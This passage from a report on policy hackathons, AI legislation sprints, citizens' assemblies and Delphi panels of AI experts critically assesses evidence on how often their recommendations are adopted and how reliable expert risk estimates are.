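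Thirty projects is a small sample, but the result is a reason for organisers to be wary of giving a prize for the most original proposal. It also suggests that judges can roughly tell a useful software project from a useless one. Usefulness may be harder to judge in policy, where nobody can try out the proposal. The computer scientists who compared model-written research ideas disagreed most about feasibility.

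Falk and colleagues tried four small language models as extra judges and found their assessments too generous. One assessment praised the practical value of a project whose description was almost empty.

### How much planning helps

*Minimal and Adaptive Coordination* (Lifshitz-Assaf, Lebovitz and Zalmanson, 2018) followed 13 projects at hackathons for assistive technology, meaning devices for people with disabilities. The textbook steps of product development include agreeing on goals, dividing up the work and keeping everyone in step. The teams that squeezed all of these into the short time available failed, according to NYU Stern's summary of the paper. In *Embrace a Little Chaos When Innovating Under Pressure*, Lifshitz-Assaf and Lebovitz advise rushed teams to skip the long planning stage, coordinate as little as they can and adjust as they go.

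This advice is plausible, but it comes from a study of only 13 teams. Nobody assigned the teams to plan more or less, so those that planned less may have had easier projects or more experienced members.

The advice may also suit devices better than policies, because improvising works when mistakes show up quickly. When a team building a robotic arm makes a mistake, the arm doesn't move, and the team knows within minutes that it has to change something. A team drafting a rule on AI in hiring could accidentally exempt every company that buys its software from abroad and not notice all weekend. An official or lawyer who comes by every few hours to look for mistakes could give a policy team some of the same quick feedback.

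Wu, in *Iterative Coordination and Innovation*, reports a study of software development at a hackathon, followed by a laboratory experiment. More frequent coordination meetings, with more chances to change priorities, produced work that was more valuable and better integrated but less novel. An organiser who wants new ideas could therefore leave teams alone for the first day and start regular check-ins once the teams are writing up a proposal.

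### What carries over to policy memos

The 7% figure is a poor estimate of how many policy memos survive, because software needs constant upkeep and a memo does not. An app that its makers abandoned three years ago may no longer run. A memo can go unread for two years and still be as useful to a new committee chair who needs an idea on that subject, unless the technology or the law has changed.

After a memo is published, somebody still has to send it to the right official, answer objections, find a legislator to sponsor it and rewrite it when the sponsor wants something smaller. Authors usually do this in their spare time, just as hackathon programmers continue their projects, and the software studies show that programmers' effort fades quickly after an event. If policy teams behave the same way, most will do nothing for their proposal after the first week. Organisers could plan for this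 by booking meetings with officials before the event begins.

The findings on skills and plans may also apply to policy teams. A team that includes someone who has worked in the relevant ministry has skills that fit the project. A team that plans to win over three members of parliament is more like the programmers who wanted users than those who wanted to add features. This is an analogy, and researchers would have to test it.

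These measurements don't transfer to policy. Imam and colleagues could trace copied files because they are identical to the originals. Officials rarely copy a memo word for word. They take an idea from it, combine it with others and write the result in legal language, often without saying where it came from. A researcher who searched for copied text would therefore miss most of the memo's influence.

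### The Prince Edward Island policy hackathon

One of the few formal evaluations of a policy hackathon comes from Prince Edward Island, Canada's smallest province. In 2018 the provincial government, two federal bodies and a centre for new businesses brought together 49 people, most of them provincial officials. Teams of three to five each took one of ten questions, such as how to extend the tourist season or improve veterans' access to family doctors. They attended training on designing policy around its users, writing cabinet memos, collaborating and presenting. On the last day they pitched their solutions to judges.

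Cameron (2018), in *Understanding policy workers' policy innovation capacity*, evaluated whether the programme met a need, whether it achieved its aims and what effect it had. He was a policy manager in the same government at the time. He surveyed 48 participants beforehand and 38 after it ended, and interviewed eight people. Because so little time had passed, he measured the effect mainly by asking participants how they expected to behave in future.

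Of the participants who answered the second survey, 95% called the competition a valuable exercise. Respondents reported more skill and confidence in making quick decisions, and thought that the group as a whole had become better at policy work. They were less positive about the mentoring, the new policy tools and the contact with citizens.

These answers are weak evidence that anyone's work improved. Before the programme began, 94% expected the competition to be valuable, so the later 95% may mean only that it met their expectations. Eleven of the 49 did not complete the second survey, and they may have been the least satisfied. Cameron's study had no comparison group, did not test whether participants wrote better memos afterwards, and did not report what the government did with the ten proposals.

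Cameron argues that a policy hackathon can succeed without producing a new policy, because participants may leave better prepared to develop one. That is a fair standard for the Prince Edward Island programme, whose stated aims were training, networking and cooperation across government, but it would be less fair for a ministry that had promised new policies.

### Fifteen memos for Congress

Policy sprints should be easier to trace, because each memo is addressed to someone who could act on it. In spring 2024 the Federation of American Scientists ran a sprint on AI legislation as part of its Day One Project, whose claims about federal investment appeared earlier. The call for proposals, *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation*, had a deadline of 29 March and offered $1,500 for each accepted proposal. The Federation wanted bipartisan, pragmatic ideas and expected authors to spend three or four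 hours a week on them. It promised to work with its partners in Congress to advance the proposals, but warned that it could not guarantee anyone would take them up.

According to Dutta's *Policy memo published for the FAS AI Legislation Policy Sprint* (2024), the memos came out on 28 June, three months after the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) lists all fifteen. Six are about education, four about research and innovation, three about trust and safety, and two about health care.

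The call had also invited proposals on how to govern and regulate AI, but the final list has no group of memos on that subject. Judging by their titles, eight of the memos would set up a new body, programme or system, such as a national centre for AI in education or a system for reporting AI incidents. None would license AI developers or make them pay for the harm they cause. New programmes are easier for both parties to support than new restrictions, so the request for bipartisan ideas may have narrowed the range from the start, as may the applicants' own interests.

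By September 2024 a House committee had approved three AI bills that the Federation endorsed, and the Federation announced this under the sprint's label (Federation of American Scientists (2024)). One bill would extend a programme that helps universities with many minority students build up AI research. Another would provide guidance on AI for small businesses. The third would fund AI scholarships and training for teachers, which is close to the subject of two of the memos.

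The Federation endorsed the three bills but did not say that any of them came from a memo. Its chief executive said that it had judged them on their strengths. The announcement also mistakenly gives two of the bills the same number, which would make them harder to trace.

A bill approved in committee is also still far from becoming law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm updated on 16 June 2026, lists one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It deals with intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones. That subject appears in none of the fifteen titles.

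| Step in the count | Number |
|---|---|
| Memos published in June 2024 | 15 |
| AI bills endorsed by the Federation that cleared a House committee in September 2024 | 3 |
| Of those, bills that the Federation's announcement traces to a memo | 0 |
| Enacted federal AI laws on the law firm's list in June 2026 | 1 |
| Of those, laws on the subject of a memo, judging by its title | 0 |

On this evidence, none of the fifteen memos is known to have led to a bill, rule or programme. The true number could be higher, because the law firm's list covers only selected topics, Congress often puts small measures inside much larger laws, and an agency could adopt an idea without waiting for Congress.

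To count properly, a researcher would have to count each memo's requests separately. One of the education memos, for example, proposes a new research programme for AI teaching tools, faster ways to evaluate them, and a network of schools and developers to take part in trials. If the Education Department later paid for quick trials, it would have met part of one request. The researcher would still have to find out whether the department would have paid for them without the memo.

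A count of zero would not necessarily mean that the memos were bad. When the sprint began, Congress had passed none of the proposed AI frameworks and bills, so even excellent proposals were unlikely to succeed. The Federation's earlier memos mostly addressed federal agencies, which can often act without a new law. An organiser who wants results within a year would do better to write for someone who can decide alone.

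### Sponsors and quick fixes

Critics of hackathons object to more than the low survival rate of projects. Scholars whom Cameron cites argue that hackathons rely on unpaid work and shift responsibility for good public policy from governments to volunteers. They add that participants slightly improve existing procedures without asking whether those procedures should exist. McIntosh and Hardin mention a related complaint, that hackathons encourage the belief that students can solve serious social problems with a day or two of coding.

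The objection that participants work unpaid applies to some events more than others. Most participants in Prince Edward Island had government jobs, but Cameron recommends that employers adjust their workloads, which suggests that some did the programme on top of their normal work. The Federation's $1,500 payment comes to roughly $35 to $50 an hour for an author who works alone and keeps to the suggested hours.

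The sponsor's influence is harder to remove because it starts with the choice of question. In Prince Edward Island, Veterans Affairs Canada was a sponsor, and one of the ten questions was about veterans' doctors. Another team had to work out how to develop cider production despite trade barriers, so it started from the assumption that the province should produce more cider. A team could have concluded that the money would do more good elsewhere, but saying so in front of the judges would have been risky. AstraZeneca's case at the Cambridge hackathon had the same problem. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in how Europe regulates AI, held a policy hackathon in Brussels in September 2025 with Allied for Startups, a lobby group for young companies.

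Sponsors can introduce bias, but the organisation that sets a question is often the one that could use the answer, and it is more likely to read a proposal about a problem it already has. Nolte and colleagues suggest that outside partners could help projects continue, for example by proposing challenges or providing data. Excluding everyone with an interest in the outcome would make proposals more independent but probably leave them with fewer readers. A better remedy is to publish who wrote each question and who paid, and to let people on the other side of the issue write some of the questions. At an event on AI in hiring, for instance, a software company could set one case and a group of rejected applicants another.

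The complaint about quick technical fixes has some support in studies of software hackathons, since two days is enough to build a demonstration but rarely enough to find out who would maintain it. It applies less to policy hackathons, where teams write proposals instead of apps. These teams have their own quick fix, which is to propose a website, a training course or a pilot project because nobody will object to it. Judges could counter this by asking each team who would lose from its proposal, since a team that can't name anyone has probably avoided the hard part of the problem.

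Organisers reply that the main benefits are skills and contacts. Wilson agrees that many participants come to meet people and learn to work on shared code, but notes that McIntosh and Hardin's study could not measure either. He also asked readers to send him studies that had. Cameron cites an account of a hackathon in India that produced no concrete results. Days later, one participant proposed on stage at a festival that a bus full of educated Indians travel from village to village running small reform projects. Supporters could take this as proof that the event had inspired someone, though critics could reply that he had learned nothing from its failure.

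Organisers could test their claim that these events build participants' skills and contacts. Popular events turn people away, and if organisers chose at random among the qualified applicants, the rejected ones would make a good comparison group. Six months later, both groups could write a short memo on the same new question for judges who don't know who took part, and list the officials they had contacted since the event. If the participants wrote better memos or had contacted more officials, the organisers would have evidence for their claim, even if every proposal from the weekend had failed.

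## What governments did with citizens' assembly recommendations

Adoption of recommendations is easier to document for citizens' assemblies than for the other four formats. An assembly usually ends with a numbered list of recommendations to an authority that asked for them, and many authorities publish a reply, so researchers can check what happened to each one.

Most of this evidence concerns climate policy and constitutional reform, so the adoption rates are a poor guide to technology policy. Climate assemblies advised governments that already had emissions targets, plans and long lists of possible measures, so researchers could compare each recommendation with these. Ireland's best-known assemblies, on same-sex marriage and abortion, dealt with questions that voters could settle in a referendum. A government that asks an assembly about AI may have few laws or plans to compare the recommendations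 with. The ways governments deal with unwelcome advice, and the mistakes people make in counting adoptions, should be more similar across topics. There is little direct evidence on digital topics. *What to learn from three French Citizens’ Assemblies?*, by Bourdeaud and Ollivier, covers an assembly on digital policy in the French city of Poitiers that made 45 proposals, but has no data on what the city did with them.

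### How researchers code a recommendation

Researchers split an assembly's report into separate recommendations, collect the laws, budgets and official statements from before and after it, and label each recommendation as implemented, modified or rejected. Suppose an assembly recommends that every employer test its hiring software for bias once a year and publish the results. Parliament then requires large employers to run the test every three years and send the results to a regulator. Most researchers would label the recommendation as modified. A researcher who thinks the purpose was publication might label it as rejected, and a ministry reporting on its own progress would probably call it implemented.

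The reported implementation rate also depends on how governments count unfinished work. In the National Parks and Wildlife Service's *Government publishes response to recommendations of the Citizens’ Assembly on Biodiversity Loss* (2024), the Irish government counted over 90% of 159 recommendations as "in progress" or "implemented". Because that percentage combines the two categories, it doesn't show how many recommendations were implemented.

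A third choice is what to count. David Farrell, research director of Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012–14, tabulated the government's responses for the Irish Politics Forum in July 2018. He found at least some progress on eight of the convention's ten topics. That included one referendum that voters had rejected and four that the government had promised or proposed but not yet held. Only two topics, same-sex marriage and parliamentary procedure, had led to a completed change. Those two contained 14 of the convention's 38 recommendations. The adoption rate was therefore 80% of topics if one counts any progress, 20% of topics if one counts only completed changes, or at most 37% of recommendations. The rate also depended on the date, since one of the pending referendums was due that October.

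### Counting the French climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron set up the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 randomly chosen people worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% by 2030 in a socially just way. Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to voters or directly into regulations. The members made 149 proposals. About a week later he refused three of them, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and his government later weakened many others. According to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*, the members at their last meeting rated the government's response an average of 2.5 out of 10 for its chances of meeting the emissions target. The common view since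 then has been that little came of the convention.

People who checked the proposals one by one reached different totals. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) compared them with government orders and the climate bill, which parliament had not yet passed. Bourdeaud and Ollivier, both climate and democracy activists, reviewed them two years after the convention. The latest count, in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), covers the longer term.

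| Count | Taken up unchanged | Modified or partly taken up | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

In all three counts, France adopted 20% or less of the proposals unchanged. The counts differ on how many it adopted in modified form. Including those brings the totals to 47%, 83% and 71%. The two activists call the government's response disappointing, yet they found far fewer outright rejections than Courant did. Courant counted before the law had passed, which may explain part of the gap, and the activists may also have used a broader definition of "partly".

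A modified proposal can keep most of what the members wanted or almost none of it. They asked for a ban on domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the government cut the limit to two and a half hours, which covered only a few routes. The bill also made the rollout of environmental labels for products depend on an evaluation of trials. The convention's own comparison, Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021), criticises the bill for not specifying whether these were the trials already under way.

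The members also asked the government to encourage compostable packaging. The government responded that its recovery plan would pay for recycling, including €80 million to help local councils deal with food and garden waste. *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, by the French climate campaign network Réseau Action Climat, lists this proposal among 12 measures that the government considered partly or fully carried out but left out of its 2021 budget bill. France did not ignore the convention, but a 71% adoption rate means little unless the reader knows how much each modification removed from the original proposal.

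### Decisions that would have come anyway

Gdansk held Poland's first citizens' assemblies in 2016 and 2017, and its mayor declared that their recommendations would be binding. *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies*, in Deliberative Democracy Digest, describes research that found the city implemented about 75% of them. Almost a quarter were too general to assess, so the city had carried out nearly all of those that could be checked. The researcher also asked which of the adopted recommendations the city would have carried out anyway.

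But at least 11% of the recommendations came about for other reasons, such as national law or pressure from interest groups. The city had planned or carried out some of these measures before the assemblies met. Subtracting that 11% leaves at most about 64%. Some interviewees also thought that the assemblies had only brought decisions forward. One said that the decisions would probably have come anyway, "but, I think, not so fast". An earlier decision may be a small gain on a slow-moving subject, but it could be most of the benefit with AI, because a rule that arrives two years late may apply to systems nobody uses any more.

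In *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, Pfeffer and eight co-authors (2026) apply this test to 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies in several countries. For each recommendation, they asked whether the policy decision would have been the same if the assembly had never met. Bringing a decision forward counted as making a difference. They compared 410 documents from before and after the assemblies and questioned 76 insiders, including civil servants who had worked on the policies. Two coders then judged whether the evidence fitted better with the assembly having made a difference or with some other explanation. Credible confirmation from an insider could be enough to show that the assembly had made a difference, but a government's own statement that it had followed a recommendation counted for almost nothing.

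| Assembly | Who started it | Budget | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | Government | €4.5 million | 48 (33%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | Citizens and government | €450,000 | 2 (4%) |
| Austria, 2022 | Citizens and government | €2 million | 1 (1%) |
| Germany, 2021 | Civil society | €1.9 million | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament and government | £1.4 million | 0 |
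| United Kingdom, 2020 | Parliament | £520,000 | 0 |

Of the 488 recommendations, 51 (10%) changed a decision. The evidence was unclear for another 62, and counting all of them would raise the share to 23%. The Berlin government announced that it had fully or partly taken up 43 of its assembly's 47 recommendations, but the researchers found that only two had changed a decision. In France, 71% of proposals were counted as adopted and 33% changed a decision, which suggests that about half of the apparent adoptions repeated existing plans or can't be traced to the convention. This comparison is rough because two teams coded the proposals separately.

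These results depend heavily on what insiders remember and are willing to say. The researchers approached more than 450 people, and 76 took part. Those who worked closely with an assembly may give it too much credit. The researchers also stopped looking one to three years after each assembly, so they would have missed any later influence.

Recommendations that made a difference mostly helped something already under way. Twenty-nine added substance to an existing initiative, 29 gave one momentum, seven helped break a deadlock, and only eight introduced an idea that policymakers had not seriously considered (some did more than one of these things). One of the clearest successes led to a French law that requires the country to halve the rate at which it builds over open land and to reach zero net loss by 2050. According to one insider, the convention's proposal helped the government overcome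 opposition from mayors and businesses.

Pfeffer and his co-authors attribute France's lead to the president's backing and the public pressure that came with it. The president told the government to draft a law from the proposals, and journalists and campaigners watched what happened to them. Germany's assembly had no official sponsor. In Austria, the conservatives in the governing coalition came to see the assembly as a project of their Green partners. Scotland's had a sophisticated design, but some in government felt that parliament had imposed it on them. The explanation is plausible, but France also had the largest budget, lawyers to help the members write usable proposals, and a protest movement that the president needed to calm. With only one clear success among six cases, the comparison can't show which of these factors mattered most.

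Other reviews also find little effect on national policy. *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), from the British research centre CAST, suggests that governments' procedures make it hard to take up an assembly's recommendations. WRI's *Citizens' Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* finds that assemblies have more influence locally than nationally. But a study of 57 citizens' councils across Germany found only a marginal direct effect on laws and decisions, according to Climate.Table's *Climate Citizens' Councils* (2025). The climate movement that commissioned the study runs its own citizens' council, so it had some interest in finding fault with the official ones.

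The most favourable summary is *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* by People Powered, an organisation that promotes public participation. It condenses 66 studies from 24 countries into 19 findings, including that assemblies can get around deadlocks and give politicians a mandate for long-term policies. At least three studies support each finding. This is good evidence that these effects sometimes happen, but not of how often. In the six climate assemblies, they happened almost entirely in one country.

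### Cherry-picking

Critics accuse governments of "cherry-picking", or adopting only the recommendations that suit them. Font and colleagues tested this in 2018 on proposals from local participation schemes in Spain, not all of which were assemblies. According to the summary in *Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics* (2025), a proposal was more likely to be adopted if it was cheap, had outside funding, had the support of local officials and didn't challenge how the administration already worked. Making fewer proposals did not improve their chances.

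The French government was selective in a similar way. Averchenkova and colleagues found that it preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed proposals. In the French region of Occitanie, the regional council put 45 of the 52 priority measures adopted by its convention (87%) into a development plan less than seven weeks after the final session. That share may overstate the convention's influence. Bourdeaud and Ollivier report that the region had done much of the work on the plan beforehand, and that the organisers had prepared the members' work so thoroughly that they had almost drafted it themselves.

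Governments can reasonably adopt only some of an assembly's recommendations, because elected politicians also answer to people who didn't take part. French insiders told Pfeffer and his co-authors that some proposals clashed with European Union rules or the constitution, and others were vague or overlooked trade-offs. They also said the strength of the opposition often decided the outcome, which is harder to defend.

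Governments also take credit for things they were already doing. The researchers classed 284 of the six climate assemblies' recommendations that changed nothing as ignored or rejected, and 211 as adding little to existing or planned policy, with some counted in both groups. The organisers share the blame for the second group, since members apparently didn't know what their government had planned. An assembly on AI could avoid some of these redundant recommendations if officials presented their current drafts at the first meeting, though members might then be less willing to suggest something different.

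Even Ireland's successes can be read sceptically. A reader commenting on Farrell's tables suggested that the assemblies merely gave cover for referendums that the smaller coalition parties wanted but that would have caused trouble within the larger one. In Pfeffer's more favourable account, politicians agreed that the law had to change but feared the backlash, and an assembly let them share the responsibility. In both accounts, the assemblies did more to make a known option politically safe than to find a new one.

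### What the assemblies proposed

Few researchers have studied the content of the recommendations. *Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics* (Lage and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations from eleven national and European assemblies with governments' official energy and climate plans. The assemblies' lists had a considerably higher share of "sufficiency" policies, which reduce demand for energy and goods instead of only making production cleaner. They also relied more on regulation and spread their proposals more evenly across the economy. Results varied a lot between countries, and because each country had only one assembly, the cause could be local politics or the design of the assembly.

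Pfeffer and his co-authors compared each recommendation with the government's policy when the assembly began. They rated 328 of the 488 (67%) as more ambitious, 132 as about equal and one as less ambitious, and could not rate the rest. "More ambitious" meant only that the government would have to do more. An Austrian proposal to renovate every home by 2030 got the same rating as a Scottish proposal to raise awareness of the benefits of living locally. The researchers did not estimate how much either proposal would cut emissions, or whether there were enough builders to do the renovations.

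The question put to an assembly affects how ambitious its recommendations are. Members who are asked to suggest solutions to a climate crisis are unlikely to suggest doing less. Finland's assembly, which was asked to evaluate the government's proposals, appears to have been less ambitious. Members can also avoid a subject, as the French did with the carbon tax, although a fuel tax had set off the protests that led to their convention.

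Findings about the Scottish assembly depend on how its recommendations are compared with existing policy. Andrews and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the recommendations mostly fitted existing policy, but Einhauser (2025), in *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, found that most went further. She thinks the earlier study relied on the government's assessment of itself. She also found that none of the recommendations had changed a decision, partly because some were poor but mainly because the body that commissioned the assembly gave it too little support.

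A research team in Poland has developed a more detailed way to describe recommendations. The team asked officials, interest groups and independent experts to pick the best and worst recommendations from Polish assemblies and explain their choices. It put the same question to two groups of Kraków residents, one of former assembly members and one of people who had never taken part. The team used the answers and earlier research to derive categories such as a recommendation's goal, its wording, the kind of action it requires and the scope of that action. It then tried the categories on 65 recommendations drawn at random from the 656 that nine assemblies had made. The categories should make it easier to compare lists of recommendations from different assemblies. Like the experiments on deliberation, this work leaves untested whether the recommendations are better than officials' own proposals.

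### The cost of ignoring an assembly

Goovaerts and colleagues (2025), cited by Pfeffer, found that trust in the political system rises when an authority honours a citizens' assembly's recommendations and falls when it doesn't.

The French case suggests that appearances matter as much as results. Campaigners complained loudly that the government was abandoning the convention's proposals. Their pressure helped some proposals succeed, but it also persuaded much of the public that the convention had failed. As a result, by far the most influential of the six assemblies had the worst reputation for being ignored. Pfeffer warns that France may be an outlier because of its confrontational political culture. Macron also kept holding citizens' assemblies despite the discontent.

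Governments may also hope that an assembly will win support for an unpopular policy. Pfeffer and two co-authors tested this in survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans and a sample of Germans. Some people read an endorsement of a carbon tax from a citizens' assembly, and others read one from the government, an environmental group or scientists. When the tax would cost households about $50 a month, an endorsement from any source raised support. The assembly was no more persuasive than the government or the environmental group, and scientists had the largest effect. When the tax would fall on the rich and benefit poorer households, endorsements increased both support and opposition.

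The experiments may understate the effect of a famous assembly, because reading a short text in a survey is very different from following a national assembly in the news for months. But an authority that has already decided and only wants people to accept its decision could ask scientists to speak up, for much less than €4.5 million.

### Chosen experts and vague wording

Critics argue that organisers can steer the result because they choose the question and the speakers. Courant, who watched the French convention from start to finish, reports that a representative of the environment ministry had 50 minutes to address all the members, while a speaker from a think tank that favoured shrinking the economy had five. The organisers split the members into five groups of 30, and tables of about five people drafted most of the measures, so most members voted on measures they had not discussed in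 detail. Charles Girard argues in Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens’ Climate Convention* (2021) that such a broad task made members depend heavily on experts and led them to write a long, mixed list from which the government could choose. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, another account by observers, adds that the emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent.

Other observers of the convention are less worried. *Co-construction in deliberative democracy*, by Giraudet et al., found that the organisers significantly influenced the proposals but did not undermine the citizens' role. Girard himself blames how the government set up this convention, not the format. A narrower question, equal speaking time and a published reason for choosing each speaker would meet much of the criticism.

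Evidence on how far speakers sway members is mixed. In the Irish assembly, members were more likely to take up a proposal if several speakers repeated it, and the speakers' gender and communication skills also mattered. A separate study found that neither the experts' specialism nor the order in which they spoke affected members' views. If an organiser invites three lawyers to recommend a licence for AI developers and one economist to oppose it, the repetition could therefore sway members even if all four speak for the same length of time.

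In Gdansk, nearly a quarter of recommendations were too vague to check, though defenders can reply that some of these still guided officials' more specific decisions. France addressed vagueness by giving members a team of lawyers, and its government did respond more to detailed proposals. But the more the lawyers draft, the more influence they have over the result. In technology policy, a detailed clause written for this year's chatbots may also soon cover very little. A broader recommendation, such as "Tell people when a machine has made a decision about them", would last longer, but it would be harder to check whether the government had carried it out.

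## Delphi panels of AI experts

Citizens' assemblies get much of their knowledge from experts, so a government in a hurry may prefer to ask the experts directly. Researchers have asked experts about AI in four Delphi studies. The first panel met online in 2019 and 2020 to list the ethical problems of AI and choose remedies. In 2024, 29 specialists in European AI policy rated possible developments and policy options. In early 2025, 24 American experts judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against catastrophic harm. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how much harm 24 AI risks could do.

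### Ranking the dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran the largest of these panels, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gave 10 points to the top level was estimating a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from that risk by late 2030.

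The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody takes new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers did not define these efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
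| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Racing between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, it still put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%. The 5% figure assumes mitigations, though it is easy to quote as the panel's general forecast.

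"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, the worldwide collapse of democracy, or a total surveillance state. Treating the first two as equal values a life at $100,000, while regulators usually use figures in the millions. Readers probably think of the deaths, but some of the experts may have been thinking of the money. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. Their scale also has no category for a loss of $50 billion, because "severe" losses stop at $10 billion.

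The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. They say their panel's estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting websites, but that allows a tenfold difference, such as between 20% and 2%, which would matter a great deal to a regulator.

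The panel was not much help in ranking the risks. On the five-point severity scale, the top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49. All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that worried them most, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have got about 12.5%.

The experts agreed more about who should act. They gave the companies that make general-purpose AI models, and the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them, median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the panel rated them among the most vulnerable. The responsibility score combined who ought to act, who is able to, and whose failure would let the harm happen, so a regulator that scored 5 can't tell whether the panel was asking it to do more or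 blaming it for doing too little.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public page about the results, says that experts "point to three implications": stronger controls, rules with enforcement, and international coordination. The survey did not ask the panel to rate remedies, so this claim goes beyond its results. Saeri and colleagues state this limit in their paper and add that a severe risk may be one that nobody knows how to reduce.

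### Choosing remedies

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi, the variant meant to bring out disagreement. The first round, in April and May 2024, had 18 questions, many of them asking how likely and how desirable a development was. The second round closed on 18 June and had 12 questions, which focused on policy options.

The main tension they found was between what experts wanted and what they expected, on scales from 1 to 5.

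| Development | Average desirability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global treaties or bodies for AI by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions on AI | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

The experts also disagreed with each other. Some worried mainly about harms in the next few years, and others about losing control of very advanced systems. They disagreed about whether international cooperation should focus on the most advanced AI, and about whether the EU's rules would spread abroad because companies prefer to follow a single standard everywhere.

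Support for citizen participation weakened when the 21 panelists had to rank it against four other priorities. It came last, but the five rank totals were close, running from 59 to 66. Random rankings would give each priority about 63.

The panel was clearer about how to keep the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, up to date. It gave 4.44 out of 5 to money and staff for the authorities that enforce the law, 3.61 to technology-neutral wording, and 3.39 to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision. The experts also wanted public computing infrastructure (4.42) and tougher competition rules for dominant firms (4.32), but were lukewarm about building up large European AI companies (2.79).

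Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the policy Delphi is especially well suited to uncertain, fast-changing subjects, but their results give this only modest support. They found more agreement, or at least more neutral answers, than they had expected, and on the controversial questions the written comments were more informative than the scores. They had predicted that a policy Delphi would work better than a consensus-seeking one, but they didn't run a consensus panel for comparison. They also note that later events bore out some of the panel's expectations, such as the lack of tough safety restrictions on large models, though that was a prediction of little change, which is easier to get right than most.

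The American panel took nearly the opposite view of voluntary measures from the European panel, where about 80% had disagreed with continuing to rely on industry to regulate itself. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a RAND report, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 experts about 11 categories of measures in three rounds during January and February 2025. The experts thought most of the categories were of uncertain desirability and feasibility. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors.

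Both panels may have been right about their own setting. The Europeans were saying what the EU should do, with a new law about to take effect. The Americans were also judging what was feasible, and they thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years. A lobbyist could still cite either panel as representing expert opinion in general.

Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, gave their panel more freedom by starting with open questions about the problems and how to address them. They combined the answers with their own research into a list of 52 measures, and the panel rated each one for desirability, feasibility and probability. Stahl and colleagues averaged the three scores and sent the 15 highest-scoring measures to a last round, in which 43 people could choose three each.

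The most popular choice, thorough methods for testing AI systems, got 16 votes. The final 15 options included education campaigns, investigative journalism and open letters, but no laws. Stahl and colleagues had expected the experts to agree on specific remedies. They suggest this didn't happen because "AI" is too broad a term to have clear remedies and the problems are too entangled to solve one at a time.

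The scoring may also have contributed. A new law might get 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability, averaging 3.3, while a code of conduct that many companies already have might get 3, 4.5 and 4.5, averaging 4. The code would then reach the last round and the law wouldn't, although the panel thought the law much more desirable. Stahl and colleagues did find that existing measures, such as codes and expert groups, scored higher on probability than on desirability.

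An official can use a proposal only if it names something to do and someone to do it. The panel of 272 was not asked for such proposals and produced none. The European panel produced about three: more resources for enforcement, public computing infrastructure, and stricter use of competition law. The American study produced two: disclosure programmes for AI risks and legal protection for researchers who look for them. The 2020 panel's winning idea comes close, but its supporters named different actors to carry it out: "global experts", "Europe", "industries" and an "AI coalition".

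The Delphi panels yielded about five proposals, which is a generous count because none included a budget or a draft clause. The organisers had also written most of the options. The panels were better at sorting options than at generating them, as the averaging model predicts, and a ministry could use one to narrow down proposals from a sprint.

### Who took part and who left

The usual complaint about expert panels is that organisers invite people they know. All three studies with published recruitment details offer some support for this complaint.

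| Study | Invited | Took part | Drop-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 826 traceable invitations, plus volunteers | 272 | 58 (21%) did not finish all three rounds |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 203 | 22, then 19 | 10 of the first 22 did not return |
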